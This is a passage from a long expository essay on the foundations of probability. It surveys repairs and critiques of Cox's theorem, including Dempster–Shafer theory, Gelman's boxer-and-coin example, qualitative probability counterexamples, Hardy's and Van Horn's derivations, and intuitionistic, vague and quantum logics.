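Arnborg's last step also has a gap. He relied on the claim that every partially ordered field can be totally ordered, but the complex numbers are a counterexample. They can be partially ordered in a way compatible with their arithmetic, by taking only the positive real numbers as positive, yet no total order is compatible with it.

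With this order, the only values between 0 and 1 are real numbers, so the example is not yet a problem for a theorem about plausibilities. A field is more relevant if its order is directed, meaning that every element is the difference of two positive ones. Let e be a positive infinitesimal, and consider numbers u + vi, where u and v are rational functions of e. Call such a number positive if u is positive and v/u is zero or infinitesimal. Sums, products and quotients of positive numbers are then positive. The order is also directed, because adding a large enough positive rational function of e makes any number positive.

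Both x = 1/2 and y = 1/2 + ei now lie between 0 and 1, so they can be plausibilities, and Zimmermann's axioms hold again. But (x − y)² = −e², and a square is never negative in an ordered field. So no set of extended probability distributions can represent this system either.

#### A condition that would be enough

An example with two bags of balls makes the missing condition easier to judge. The plausibility of drawing a red ball is x for one bag and y for the other. In the first procedure, someone tosses a fair coin to choose a bag and draws from it twice, replacing the ball after the first draw. In the second, they draw once from each bag. The plausibility of drawing two red balls is (x² + y²)/2 in the first procedure and xy in the second. If x and y are the ordinary probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, these are 0.41 and 0.09.

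With ordinary probabilities, the first procedure is more plausible unless x = y. In the system with rates of change, the two procedures can be equally plausible even when x and y differ. In the system with complex numbers, the second procedure, drawing once from each bag, can be more plausible. Neither result can occur if a set of distributions represents the plausibilities, because no distribution in the set can favour the second procedure, and at least one must favour the first if x and y differ.

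For the embedding to exist, the ring must have no nonzero element whose square is 0. Also, when squares are multiplied by positive elements and added, the sum must be 0 only if every term is 0. A standard theorem about ordered rings shows that these two conditions are also sufficient for an order-preserving embedding. They do not follow from Zimmermann's axioms, so they need a separate justification, perhaps from cases like the two bags.

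Arnborg's 2016 paper restates the conclusion for every plausibility calculus that can be embedded in a partially ordered ring and meets the paper's assumptions. Assumptions strong enough to support this conclusion must exclude the two systems above. The paper also shows that, with finitely many outcomes, sets of extended distributions are at least as expressive as another general approach, which describes a person's beliefs by the bets that person finds desirable.

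### Why upper and lower limits are not enough

A set of distributions is more informative than the range of probabilities it gives each proposition. Suppose that A and B exclude each other, and that two forecasters give each of them a probability between 0.2 and 0.4:

| | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasters disagree about which is more probable | (0.2, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.2) | (0.6, 0.6) |
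| One forecaster is higher on both | (0.2, 0.4) | (0.2, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.8) |

The ranges for A and B are the same in both rows, but "A or B" has a probability of exactly 0.6 in the first row and anything from 0.4 to 0.8 in the second. No function G can produce both answers from the same inputs. A sum in a ring has only one value, so neither the ranges nor the lower limits alone can be embedded in a ring with "or" as addition.

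Conditional plausibility has the same problem. If B has the value (0.5, 0.8) and "A and B" has (0.2, 0.4), then A given B has (0.4, 0.5). If "A and B" has (0.4, 0.2) instead, its range is unchanged, but A given B has (0.8, 0.25), so the lower limit of A given B drops from 0.4 to 0.25. Arnborg reports Zimmermann's observation that lower probabilities violate the ring theorem and attributes the violation to this loss of information.

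### The boxer, the wrestler and the coin

Shafer's theory, known as Dempster–Shafer theory, builds on earlier work by Arthur Dempster. Arnborg considers it probably the most serious competitor to Bayesian methods. It represents evidence as a total weight of 1 distributed over sets of possibilities. Bel(A) is the total weight of the sets in which A is true in every possibility. The theory represents ignorance by assigning weight to a set of several possibilities without dividing it among them.

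Dividing the weight on each set among its members in every possible way turns such evidence into a set of probability distributions. Bel(A) is the lowest probability of A among these distributions. Zimmermann showed that ring-valued plausibilities can represent all Dempster–Shafer measures with finitely many possibilities. Dempster–Shafer theory differs from robust Bayesian analysis in how it combines evidence. Dempster's rule treats two bodies of evidence as independent, intersects their sets, multiplies the weights, and rescales the result if some intersections are empty.

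The statistician Andrew Gelman devised an example in which the two methods disagree, and returned to it in *The boxer, the wrestler, and the coin flip, again* (2011). A boxer is to fight a wrestler, and nobody has any idea who will win. Someone also tosses a fair coin. A trustworthy witness who has seen both results then reports that either the boxer won and the coin landed heads, or the wrestler won and it landed tails.

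Under Dempster's rule, the evidence about the fight puts all its weight on the set of all four combinations. The evidence about the coin puts 1/2 on the two combinations with heads and 1/2 on the two with tails. The report puts all its weight on the set containing "boxer and heads" and "wrestler and tails". Intersecting the sets leaves a weight of 1/2 on each of these two combinations. So heads still has a probability of 1/2, and the probability that the boxer won is now exactly 1/2 too, although no one has learned anything about boxers or wrestlers.

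The robust Bayesian method uses a separate distribution for each possible probability π that the boxer wins. The coin is independent of the fight, so "boxer and heads" has probability π/2, and "wrestler and tails" has (1 − π)/2. These add up to 1/2. Given the report, the probability of heads is therefore (π/2)/(1/2) = π. The probability of heads was exactly 1/2 before the report, but afterwards it could be anything from 0 to 1, because π could be.

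Gelman was dissatisfied with both answers and complained that the robust method "degrades our inference about the coin flip". His reader Mike Grosskopf asked why the uncertainty about the fight has to carry over to the coin. In the calculation, it carries over because the report makes heads exactly as probable as the boxer's victory for each value of π.

Arnborg sided with the robust method, and extreme values of π support his choice. If the boxer was almost certain to win, a report that the results match makes heads almost certain. In a long series of such fights with π = 0.9, the coin would land heads in 90 percent of the cases where the witness reported a match. Dempster's rule gives 1/2 whatever π is. A Bayesian with a single distribution can also get 1/2, but only by giving the boxer a 1/2 probability of winning beforehand, which is a definite opinion about the fight.

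The robust answer has an odd consequence for betting. Suppose a bet on heads wins $12 or loses $10. Before the report, its expected gain is $1. After the report, it is 22π − 10 dollars, which ranges from a loss of $10 to a gain of $12. If the witness had instead reported that the results did not match, the probability of heads would be 1 − π, and the expected gain would have the same range. Someone who accepts only bets that are favourable under every distribution would take this bet before the report, while knowing that they would refuse it after either report. Van Horn argues for single numbers partly on the pragmatic ground that theories with two numbers lack the simple rule of maximising expected utility.

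## Derivations that start from comparisons or from counting

People who distrust exact numbers for their beliefs may still be willing to say that one proposition is more probable than another. Snow (2005), in *Ordinal Subjective Foundations for Finite-domain Probability Agreement*, recounts a conjecture that de Finetti made in 1949 about such comparisons. De Finetti thought that if someone ranks all the propositions about finitely many outcomes, three rules guarantee that some probability distribution agrees with the whole ranking:

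1. The ranking covers every pair of propositions, and it is transitive.
2. Uncertain propositions rank above impossibility and below certainty.
3. If C excludes both A and B, then A is at least as probable as B exactly when "A or C" is at least as probable as "B or C".

The third rule is plausible in ordinary cases. If Alice is more likely than Bob to win a race, then "Alice or Carol wins" should be more likely than "Bob or Carol wins".

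### Five outcomes that no probability fits

In 1959 Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg refuted the conjecture with an example that has five outcomes, and therefore 2⁵ = 32 propositions. One can build such an example from weights. Give the outcomes a, b, c, d and e the weights 2, 4, 5, 7 and 10, and rank each proposition by its total weight. This leaves nine ties, each between two propositions. In four of them the propositions have no outcome in common, and we break those four as follows:

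| More probable | Less probable | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|
| d | a or c | 7 |
| b or c | a or d | 9 |
| a or e | c or d | 12 |
| a, c or d | b or e | 14 |

The other five ties come from adding the same outcomes to both sides of one of these four, so we break them the same way. For example, "b or d" ranks above "a, b or c". All three of de Finetti's rules now hold.

Yet no probability distribution agrees with the ranking. If one did, the left column would add up to 2a + b + 2c + 2d + e, where each letter now stands for the probability of that outcome. The right column has the same sum, so this number would be greater than itself. Any three of the rows, without the fourth, are compatible with some distribution.

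The ranking also has well-behaved functions S and G. If we number the propositions from 0 to 31 in order of probability, S(x) is 31 − x, and by the third rule G is strictly increasing. Such functions are therefore not enough to produce probability, even when only "or" and "not" are involved.

Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg also found the conditions missing from the rules. Conder and Slinko, in *A Counterexample to Fishburn's Conjecture on Finite Linear Qualitative Probability*, describe them as an infinite set of "cancellation" conditions that, together with de Finetti's third rule, are necessary and sufficient for a ranking to have an agreeing probability. In 1964 the logician Dana Scott put the idea in a simple form, in which an agreeing probability exists unless some list of comparisons, at least one of them strict, has every outcome appearing equally often on both sides.

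Snow interprets Scott's condition in terms of bets. Suppose each proposition in the table comes with a ticket that pays $1 if it is true. Someone with this ranking prefers the left-hand ticket in every row, and so expects the four tickets on the left to pay more in total than the four on the right. But the two sets always pay the same amount. Each set pays $2 if the outcome is a, c or d, and $1 if it is b or e. Nobody loses money, and Snow thinks the person has done badly at picking propositions that will turn out true, but has not broken any rule of rational belief.

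A different repair adds coin tosses or similar events to the original outcomes, much as Halpern's second version of Cox's theorem does. Snow doubts that de Finetti would have welcomed it, because de Finetti wanted a purely subjective foundation. Cox had complained in 1946 that such devices were "tool marks" left by frequentist thinking.

### Hardy's scales

Hardy's *Scaled Boolean Algebras* starts with a map that gives every proposition a value in some ordered set. Hardy calls the map a scaling if it meets two conditions. The first is that if A implies B but B does not imply A, then A has a lower value than B. The second uses relative negation. If L implies A and A implies U, the negation of A relative to L and U is "L, or else U and not A". For a roll of a die, if L is "1" and U is "at most 4", the relative negation of "1 or 2" is "1, 3 or 4". The second condition is that, among propositions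 between the same L and U, those with higher values have relative negations with lower values, and those with equal values have relative negations with equal values.

De Finetti's third rule follows in two steps. Suppose that C excludes A and B, and that A is no more probable than B. A and B both lie between impossibility and "not C". Relative negation reverses their order, so "neither A nor C" is at least as probable as "neither B nor C". Ordinary negation reverses the order again, so "A or C" is no more probable than "B or C". Hardy uses this result three times to prove that, for exclusive A and B, the value of "A or B" depends only on the values of A and B, and rises when either of them does. Hardy therefore derives the existence of G, which Reichenbach and Aczél had to assume.

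But the ranking of the five outcomes is also a scaling, so Hardy needs further conditions, including a total order on the values and dividedness. Dividedness requires that whenever A is less probable than B, some subcase of B is exactly as probable as A. Two outcomes with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3 violate this condition, but it holds if the more probable outcome is split into two equally probable ones.

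No amount of splitting can repair the five-outcome ranking. In a divided scale one can add values as long as the total does not exceed certainty, and one can subtract a smaller value from a larger one. Adding the second and third rows of the table gives

a + b + c + e > a + c + d + d.

Subtracting a and c leaves b + e > d + d. By the fourth row, a + c + d > b + e, so a + c + d > d + d. Subtracting d leaves a + c > d, which contradicts the first row. Hardy proves that, for finite problems, one can split the outcomes to obtain a divided scale if and only if some probability measure preserves the comparisons.

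Hardy's last condition is Archimedean, so it excludes infinitesimal values. Together, the three conditions imply that a probability measure exists. The proof first extends addition beyond certainty by attaching a whole number to each value, as when carrying in arithmetic. On the probability scale, for example, 0.7 and 0.6 add up to one whole and 0.3. In general, if x + y would exceed certainty, Hardy takes the remainder to be the value of "A and B" when A and B have values x and y and "A or B" is certain. On the probability scale, this remainder is x + y − 1. The total order determines whether a sum needs a carry, and dividedness ensures that propositions with the required values exist.

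The pairs of whole numbers and values form a totally ordered group, a system with addition, subtraction and a compatible order. The mathematician Otto Hölder proved that any Archimedean group of this kind can be embedded in the real numbers under addition. As in an Archimedean field, the fractions below a value determine its real number, where m/n lies below v if n copies of v exceed m copies of certainty.

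One can also find the number by repeated subtraction. Suppose v fits into certainty twice with remainder r, and r fits into v exactly three times. Then v = 3r and certainty is 2v + r = 7r, so v is 3/7.

Hardy derives the product rule from the same procedure, without assuming that F exists. He adopts a version of Savage's "sure-thing principle", which says that if A is no more probable than B supposing C, and also no more probable supposing "not C", then A is no more probable than B overall. If either of the first two comparisons is strict, so is the last. It follows that comparing "A and C" with "B and C" gives the same result as comparing A with B supposing C. "A and C" therefore fits into C as many times as A, supposing C, fits into certainty, and every later step of the subtraction also matches. So P(A|C) is the ratio of P(A and C) to P(C).

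Halpern's twelve-outcome system satisfies the sure-thing principle, because his δ is too small to reverse a strict comparison and does not break any ties. But it lacks dividedness. For instance, outcome 1 is more plausible than outcome 2, but has no subcase that is exactly as plausible as outcome 2. Hardy's theorem therefore requires additional propositions, as most repairs of Cox's theorem do.

Hardy defends the Archimedean condition by arguing that propositions carry only a finite amount of information. A proposition with a positive value below the probability of n heads in a row, for every n, would have to convey infinitely more information than any of those outcomes. This reasoning excludes "every toss in an endless series lands heads", the proposition that defenders of infinitesimals care about. Hardy calls it "unfortunate" that he must also rely on a total order. Suitable sets of probability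 distributions also define scalings, but these are only partially ordered. He conjectured that his theorem on the existence of a measure holds for partial orders too, but did not know how to prove it.

### Van Horn's four requirements

Hardy's theorem, like Cox's, leaves the probabilities of the individual outcomes open. The theorem in Van Horn's 2017 paper determines them as well. He treats plausibility as an extension of classical propositional logic, in which letters stand for statements that are true or false, and "and", "or" and "not" combine them. The premise X must contain everything the reasoner knows, and a single function gives (A|X) for all subjects. Van Horn requires this function to preserve four features of logical consequence:

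1. Replacing a premise or conclusion with a logically equivalent one changes nothing. For conclusions, equivalence given the premise is enough.
2. Defining a new letter as an abbreviation does not change the plausibility of any statement that does not use the letter.
3. Adding a consistent premise that has no letters in common with the rest of the problem changes nothing.
4. If the premise guarantees that A implies B, but not that B implies A, then A is strictly less plausible than B.

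Van Horn does not assume that plausibilities are numbers or that F, S or G exists, and the fourth requirement assumes only a partial order. He still proves that, after a rescaling, (A|X) must be the fraction of the truth assignments satisfying X that also satisfy A, where a truth assignment is a choice of "true" or "false" for each letter.

Take the plausibility of A given "A or B". Two letters have four truth assignments:

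| A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | true |
| true | false | true |
| false | true | true |
| false | false | false |

"A or B" is true in three of them, and A is true in two of those three, so the plausibility is 2/3.

The proof turns every such question into one about a list of cases. In this example, we define three new letters, T₁ for "A and B", T₂ for "A and not B", and T₃ for "B and not A". By the second requirement, adding these definitions leaves the plausibility of A unchanged. Given the premise and the definitions, A is equivalent to "T₁ or T₂", so we can ask about that instead. We can also rewrite the premise and definitions together as "exactly one of T₁, T₂ and T₃ is true", plus definitions of A as "T₁ or T₂" and of B as "T₁ or T₃". The letters A and B now appear only in their own definitions, so the second requirement lets us drop them. This leaves the plausibility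 of "T₁ or T₂" when exactly one of three cases is true. Any other question with two favourable cases out of three reduces to the same question.

By the third requirement, only the ratio of favourable cases to total cases matters. Adding an unrelated premise that exactly one of four other statements is true turns two cases out of three into eight out of twelve, without changing the plausibility. Similarly, three cases out of four are as plausible as nine out of twelve. By the fourth requirement, nine favourable cases out of twelve are strictly more plausible than eight, so 3/4 ranks above 2/3. The total order is thus a result of the theorem rather than an assumption.

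Without the fourth requirement, the three values of the horse race would be enough, since that system satisfies the other three requirements. A reader of Van Horn's post *Bayesian probability theory as extended logic* objected that the fourth requirement is a strong assumption because it gives every logically possible world a nonzero probability. Van Horn replied that if the premise does not rule out a world, there is no basis for giving that world probability 0. The reply depends on the premise containing all of the reasoner's information.

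### Where indifference comes in

Equal plausibility of cases is not one of the four requirements, but the first two together imply it. Suppose a forecaster gives A, "it will rain tomorrow", a plausibility of 0.3 with no premise. Adding the definition "B if and only if A", where B is an unused letter, leaves A at 0.3 and gives B the same plausibility, because the two are now equivalent. The same sentence can also serve as a definition of A in terms of B, so dropping it leaves B at 0.3 with no premise. If we instead define B as "not A", the same steps give B a plausibility of 0.7. The two values for B contradict each other unless the forecaster starts by giving A a plausibility of 1/2.

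The argument works because the letters have no meaning beyond what the premise gives them. The sentence "B if and only if A" adds no information about the weather if B is a new abbreviation, but it is evidence if B already means that a certain barometer is falling. Van Horn's function gives the same value in both cases unless the premise also describes the barometer, so it treats every unused letter as new.

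In Gelman's example of the boxer and the coin, Van Horn's theorem gives the boxer a 1/2 chance of winning from the start, so the probability of heads stays at 1/2 after the witness's report. Ignorance about two propositions now makes them equally plausible, which also removes the incomparable plausibilities of the previous section.

Van Horn defends the equal weights by asking what else would be reasonable when the premise says only that one of the cases is true. He argues that unequal probabilities come from a more detailed premise. One of his examples is Joseph Bertrand's puzzle about three boxes with two drawers each. One box contains two gold coins, one contains two silver coins, and one contains a coin of each kind. Someone opens the first drawer of the second box and finds gold. Six arrangements of the three boxes fit this observation, and the other drawer holds gold in four of them,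 so the probability of gold there is 2/3. Considering only that drawer's two possible contents, gold or silver, and weighting them equally would give 1/2.

The forecaster can get 0.3 in a similar way, from the premise that exactly one of ten statements is true and that it will rain if and only if one of the first three is true. But these ten statements need not describe anything the forecaster knows about the weather, and the forecaster must already have settled on 0.3 to choose three of them. Van Horn leaves open whether propositions can express all background information, including a mere tendency for things to occur together.

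### Which premise?

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had rejected equal weights for all truth assignments because they would prevent anyone from learning from experience. If one letter stands for "the first ball drawn from a bag is red", another for "the second is red", and so on, then the probability that the next ball is red is still 1/2 after a hundred red balls. Van Horn answers that the premise should describe how the draws are connected.

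A small version of his construction uses a bag of two balls, from which someone draws one, puts it back and draws again. The premise is that the bag contains zero, one or two red balls, that each draw picks ball 1 or ball 2, and that if only one ball is red, it is ball 1. This allows 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 truth assignments. The first draw is red in six of them, and both draws are red in five. Drawing red first therefore raises the probability of red on the second draw from 1/2 to 5/6.

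Another person might describe the same bag by using a separate letter for each ball to stand for "this ball is red". There are then four possible bags and 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 truth assignments. The first draw is red in eight of these and both draws are red in six, so the probability that the second draw is red, given that the first was, is 3/4.

Van Horn proves that some changes of language leave all plausibilities the same. For instance, one can describe a quantity with three possible values by saying which value it has, or by saying for each value whether the quantity is at most that large. The plausibilities stay the same because the truth assignments in the two languages correspond one to one. But the two descriptions of the bag have 12 and 16 truth assignments, which cannot correspond one to one. Van Horn would say that these descriptions express different information, and he quotes Jaynes's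 view that different rules for learning from experience correspond to different prior information.

This position is consistent, but it limits Van Horn's theorem, which determines the starting probabilities only after someone has chosen a premise. Two people who know equally little about a bag can choose different premises and disagree, as they can about life near Sirius.

### A short proof from rescaling

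Dupré and Tipler (2009), in *New Axioms for Rigorous Bayesian Probability*, derive the rules with a proof they call trivial. They assign a "plausible value" to any unknown number and treat a proposition as a number, 1 if true and 0 if false. Their strong rescaling axiom says that if an unknown X has plausible value v, then aX + b has plausible value av + b, for any fixed numbers a and b. Since "not A" is 1 − A, setting a = −1 and b = 1 gives the rule S(x) = 1 − x.

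The derivation of the product rule adapts Cox's assumption about "and". If two unknowns have the same plausible value supposing B, then their products with B must also have the same plausible value. Suppose the candidate's nomination has plausibility 0.6, and her election, if she is nominated, has plausibility 0.5. Supposing that she is nominated, a ticket that pays $1 if she wins the election has the same plausible value as a certain 50 cents. So a ticket that pays $1 if she wins both contests has the same value as one that pays 50 cents if she is nominated. By rescaling, that value is half of 60 cents, or 30 cents.

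Because of the rescaling axiom, the proof needs no continuity, associativity or extra propositions. Under this axiom, multiplying the first input of F by a number multiplies the output by the same number. Since F(1, y) = y, it follows that F(x, y) = xy, which excludes Halpern's counterexample. Dupré and Tipler, in *The Cox Theorem Unknowns and Plausible Value*, justify the axiom by saying that one should be able to state a plausibility on a scale from any a to any b.

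That demand is reasonable, but their axiom goes further. Changing the unit for all plausibilities only changes the notation, whereas the axiom requires a ticket with half the prize to have half the value. Someone who uses squared probabilities can also multiply every value by 100, but they violate the axiom because their plausibilities for A and "not A" do not add up to the plausibility of certainty. The axiom therefore assumes both the probability scale and the linear rule for expected values.

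### Symmetries of a lattice

Knuth and Skilling (2010), in *Foundations of Inference*, assume much less about the scale. They arrange propositions in a lattice and assign each one a real number. The lattice is ordered by implication, and any two elements in it have an "and" and an "or". Like Reichenbach and Aczél, they begin with "or", but they don't use continuity or negation.

Knuth and Skilling derive the sum rule from two symmetries. Adding the same exclusive alternative to two propositions must preserve their order, and the grouping of "A or B or C" must not matter. They prove that the combination rule is then addition on some scale. For "and", they consider chains in which A implies B and B implies C. The plausibility of A given C must be determined by those of A given B and of B given C, and the grouping of longer chains must not matter either. This rule is therefore also addition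 on some scale, but the sum rule has already fixed the scale for plausibilities. The two rules are compatible only if the change between the scales is a logarithm, so plausibilities multiply along a chain.

*Cost-Based Intuitionist Probabilities on Spaces of Graphs, Hypergraphs and Theorems* (2017) calls this derivation "much more elegant" than Cox's, but notes that equations for real-valued functions are still central to the proof. The derivation also needs those equations to hold over enough values. The five-outcome ranking, with propositions numbered from 0 to 31, satisfies both symmetries for "or" wherever suitable exclusive propositions exist, yet no rescaling turns its G into addition. Knuth and Skilling exclude this ranking by requiring the symmetries to hold for arbitrary values, and they allow as many outcomes as are needed for the desired precision.

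They also keep every problem finite. This excludes the earlier example of infinitesimal plausibilities relabelled as fractions, even though that example satisfies both symmetries for "or". Their rules, like Cox's, allow A to have any probability between 0 and 1 given the premise "A or B", whereas Van Horn's count gives exactly 2/3.

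## The classical logic that the theorems assume

Van Horn's count of truth assignments requires every letter to be either true or false, and the other derivations also rely on laws of classical logic. In *The philosophical significance of Cox's theorem* (2004), the philosopher Mark Colyvan argued that the theorem does not show probability to be the only coherent way to represent uncertainty, because Cox's proof uses two of these laws. They are double negation, which makes "not not A" equivalent to A, and excluded middle, which makes "A or not A" always true. Where someone has reason to doubt these laws, the proof gives them no reason to use probability.

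Only a few steps use the laws specific to classical logic. The half of Cox's proof that turns F into multiplication doesn't need them, because it only regroups "A and B and C". The equation S(S(x)) = x, however, expresses the law of double negation, and the stronger equation for S uses that law again. In the example of the candidate, the proof applied S to the plausibility of "she does not win the nomination". This gives the plausibility of that statement's negation, which the proof then treats as the plausibility of "she wins the nomination".

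Van Horn's version also uses one of De Morgan's laws to replace "not (A and B)" with "not A or not B". Holik, Plastino and Sáenz (2018) point out in *Natural information measures in Cox' approach for contextual probabilistic theories* that Cox used double negation and a De Morgan law again to derive the rule for "or".

A proof relies on excluded middle wherever it uses the fact that A or "not A" must be true to show that their plausibilities add up to certainty. The derivations that start from "or" do this in their last step, and Arnborg and Sjödin's equation G(x, S(x)) = 1 depends on the same law.

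### Vague statements

Vagueness is one common reason to doubt excluded middle. Williams (2013), in *Probability and nonclassical logic*, imagines a colour swatch on the border between red and orange. Many people find it implausible that the swatch must be either red or not red, because there seems to be no fact of the matter.

Defenders of Cox can reply that vagueness is about degrees of truth, while the theorem is about degrees of belief. Van Horn quotes Dubois and Prade's remark that some properties are a matter of degree "even when information is complete". He also suggests two ways to handle vague statements. One is to treat "Jim has a beard" as true or false, as an engineering approximation. The other is to replace "Jim is tall" with "Mary said that Jim is tall", which is much less vague.

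The distinction is sound, but people also have beliefs about vague statements. Someone who has never met Jim can wonder whether he is tall. Williams argues that if a person doubts excluded middle for Patchy, rationality cannot require them to be certain that Patchy is red or not red, although probability theory does require it. Williams extends the argument to people who are merely undecided about the logic.

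Suppose that Patchy is in a sealed envelope, and that an observer gives probability 0.5 to a clearly red swatch, 0.3 to a borderline one and 0.2 to a clearly orange one. Williams describes ordinary probabilities as averages of the beliefs that an omniscient person would have in each case, and suggests changing those ideal beliefs to suit a different logic. The observer's belief that Patchy is red then depends on how strongly an omniscient person would believe a borderline claim. In one simple three-valued logic, if "Patchy is red" is borderline, so are "Patchy is not red" and both combinations of the two:

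| Ideal belief in a borderline claim | Red | Not red | Red or not red | Red and not red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.3 |

Only the middle row agrees with S(x) = 1 − x, and even there "red or not red" is not certain. Under supervaluationism, "red or not red" is true because it is true wherever one draws the line, although neither half is true by itself. The observer would then give 0.5 to "red", 0.2 to "not red" and 1 to "red or not red". Shafer's belief functions would give the same numbers if the observer put a weight of 0.3 on "red" and "not red" together, without dividing it between them.

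The reply about degrees of truth therefore answers Colyvan only in part. Cox's theorem can still apply to the observer's beliefs about which kind of swatch is in the envelope, if "clearly red" and "borderline" are precise. But it does not determine how strongly the observer should believe that Patchy is red. Anyone who restricts the theorem to precise statements accepts Colyvan's point that it does not cover every kind of uncertainty.

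### Intuitionistic probability

In intuitionistic logic, establishing "A or B" requires establishing A or establishing B. "A or not A" is not a general law, because there may be no way to establish either half. *Limits of Bayesianism* (2011), a blog post about Colyvan's paper, notes the irony that Kolmogorov helped axiomatise both this logic and classical probability.

Weatherson (2003), in *From Classical to Intuitionistic Probability*, gives four rules that work with either logic:

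1. Logical falsehoods have probability 0.
2. Logical truths have probability 1.
3. If A implies B, then A is at most as probable as B.
4. P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B).

If B is "not A", the last term, P(A and B), is 0 in both classical and intuitionistic logic. Classical logic makes "A or not A" certain, so P(A) and P(not A) add up to 1. In intuitionistic logic they add up to P(A or not A), which can be less than 1.

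Weatherson uses Gilbert Harman's point that a bet on whether someone committed a murder pays only if the truth comes out. Suppose the chance is 0.5 that investigators will establish a suspect's guilt, 0.2 that they will establish innocence, and 0.3 that they will never find out. A ticket that pays $1 if they establish guilt is then worth 50 cents, and one that pays $1 if they establish innocence is worth 20 cents. Anyone who sells both for 70 cents loses 30 cents if investigators find out, but keeps the 70 cents if they don't. The usual betting argument treats this sale as a sure loss because it assumes that one of the tickets must pay. Weatherson argues that degrees of belief are safe from sure loss in bets of this kind exactly when they are intuitionistic probabilities.

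Here Cox's function S does not exist, because the probability of a statement does not determine the probability of its negation. Guilt has probability 0.5 and its negation 0.2, but "heads" on a coin toss that everyone will see has probability 0.5 and so does its negation. Double negation also fails. In this logic, "not A" holds once no future discovery could establish A. Suppose a proof of A always remains possible, and the chance of anyone finding it is 0.7. Then "not A" has probability 0 and "not not A" has probability 1, while A has probability 0.7.

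Derivations that start from "or" carry over better to intuitionistic logic, because regrouping and the distributive law are both valid there. But they give an addition rule only for exclusive propositions, and Weatherson shows that this is weaker than his fourth rule. In his example, p and q are unrelated, everything that follows from "p or q" has probability 1, and everything else has probability 0. The probabilities of exclusive propositions then add correctly, but "p or q" has probability 1 even though p and q each have probability 0. In classical logic, we could rule this out by splitting q into "q and p" and "q and not p", a step that needs excluded middle.

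Shafer's belief functions also allow low belief in both A and "not A", but they do so by dropping the addition rule, so "A or not A" stays certain. Weatherson keeps the addition rule and drops that certainty instead. On his approach, someone with no evidence about life near Sirius could give probability 0 even to "there is life near Sirius or there is not". This is hard to accept unless the belief is really about what someone will discover.

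If it is, classical probability can also handle the example, because "someone will discover life" and "someone will discover that there is none" exclude each other and leave room for a third possibility. More generally, by a standard theorem about distributive lattices, any function that satisfies Weatherson's four rules is part of an ordinary probability function on a larger, classical set of propositions. Intuitionistic probability therefore supports Colyvan's objection to Cox's rule for "not", but it is less of a rival to classical probability than it first appears.

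### Quantum propositions

The usual logic of quantum theory keeps double negation and excluded middle but drops the distributive law. An electron's spin, measured along any direction, is either up or down. Let A be "up along x" and B "up along z", where x and z are at right angles. No state of the electron makes A and B both certain, so in this logic "A and B" is impossible, and so is "A and not B". But "B or not B" is always true, so "A and (B or not B)" is equivalent to A. The distributive law would make it equivalent to "(A and B) or (A and not B)" as well, so A would be impossible too.

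Cox's function F cannot cover this case, because it would have to give two different values for the same inputs. If the electron starts up along z, A has plausibility 1/2, and B also has plausibility 1/2 supposing that a measurement has given A. "A and B" has plausibility 0, whereas for two coin tosses the same inputs give 1/4.

*Generalized probabilities in statistical theories* (Holik, Massri and colleagues, 2016) describes a variant of Cox's method that starts from "or" and so avoids F. When one proposition implies the negation of another, the associativity of "or" makes their plausibilities add on some scale, and S(x) is 1 − x. However, Weatherson's fourth rule fails. For the electron that starts up along z, P(A) + P(B) is 1/2 + 1 = 3/2, while P(A or B) + P(A and B) is 1 + 0 = 1. *A discussion on the origin of quantum probabilities* (2012) concludes that the failure of the distributive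 law "forbids the derivation of a Kolmogorovian probability".

Deriving the formula that physicists use from these rules also requires a theorem by Andrew Gleason. The theorem does not cover a single electron's spin, where the rules only link each direction to its opposite and so allow probabilities that quantum theory excludes.

The quantum calculus shows that Cox's method gives different results when applied to a different logic. It is weaker evidence that people need new rules for their beliefs about experiments. Holik and colleagues describe a quantum state as a collection of ordinary probability distributions, one for each experiment, so the ordinary rules are enough for someone who asks only how plausible a result is if a particular measurement takes place. Philip Goyal, Knuth and Skilling kept the distributive law even for quantum theory by reasoning about sequences of measurement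 results.

Grillo (2026), in *The universal logic of repeated experiments*, takes a first step towards combining quantum logic with Terenin and Draper's idea of repetition. Grillo starts with the propositions about one run of an experiment and constructs the propositions about any number of runs. The new propositions obey the distributive law exactly when the original ones do, so repeating a quantum experiment does not make its logic classical. The construction assumes double negation, which excludes intuitionistic logic. Grillo describes Cox-style axioms for this setting as work in progress, so the paper contains no new theorem about plausibility.

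### "All" and "some"

The writer David Chapman objects that Cox's theorem extends only propositional logic, which represents "every raven is black" by a single letter with no logical connection to "this raven is black". Predicate logic, which has "all" and "some", supplies the connection.

Propositional logic is enough for a finite list of named things. With three people, "everyone likes someone" is an "and" of three parts, each an "or" of three statements such as "Ann likes Bob". If nothing else is known, there are 2⁹ = 512 truth assignments to count in Van Horn's method. Any given person likes at least one of the three in 7 cases out of 8, so the statement is true in 7³ = 343 assignments and its plausibility is 343/512, or about 0.67.

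A statement about infinitely many ravens would need an infinite "and", which Cox's rules do not cover. A commenter on *Bayesian probability theory as extended logic* hopes to close the gap with Kolmogorov's framework, which allows infinite sequences of "and" and "or". The logician Haim Gaifman proved a result of this kind in 1964. If everything has a name, and the probability of an "all" statement is the limit of the probabilities of longer and longer finite lists of its instances, joined by "and", then the probabilities of statements without "all" or "some" determine all the others. So the extension is possible, but the condition about limits is an extra assumption, much like countable additivity.

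The commenter also recalls that "all" statements had probability zero in Carnap's system. The same thing happens if every proportion of black ravens from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. The probability that the first n ravens are all black is then 1/(n + 1). After 99 black ravens, the next is black with probability 100/101, but the probability that an infinite series of them are all black is still 0. Cox's rules also allow us to give "every raven is black" a probability of 0.1 at the start and spread the rest evenly over the proportions. After 99 black ravens, its probability rises to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9/100), or about 0.92.

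In the comments on *probability theory does not extend logic*, a reader supports Chapman by arguing from intuitionistic logic that it is a bad idea to represent belief by a single number. Van Horn answers that his later theorem derives the single number instead of assuming it. But the derivation relies on features of classical propositional logic, so it will not persuade an intuitionist, and it does not cover the quantifiers "all" and "some".

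### Theorems that nobody has proved yet

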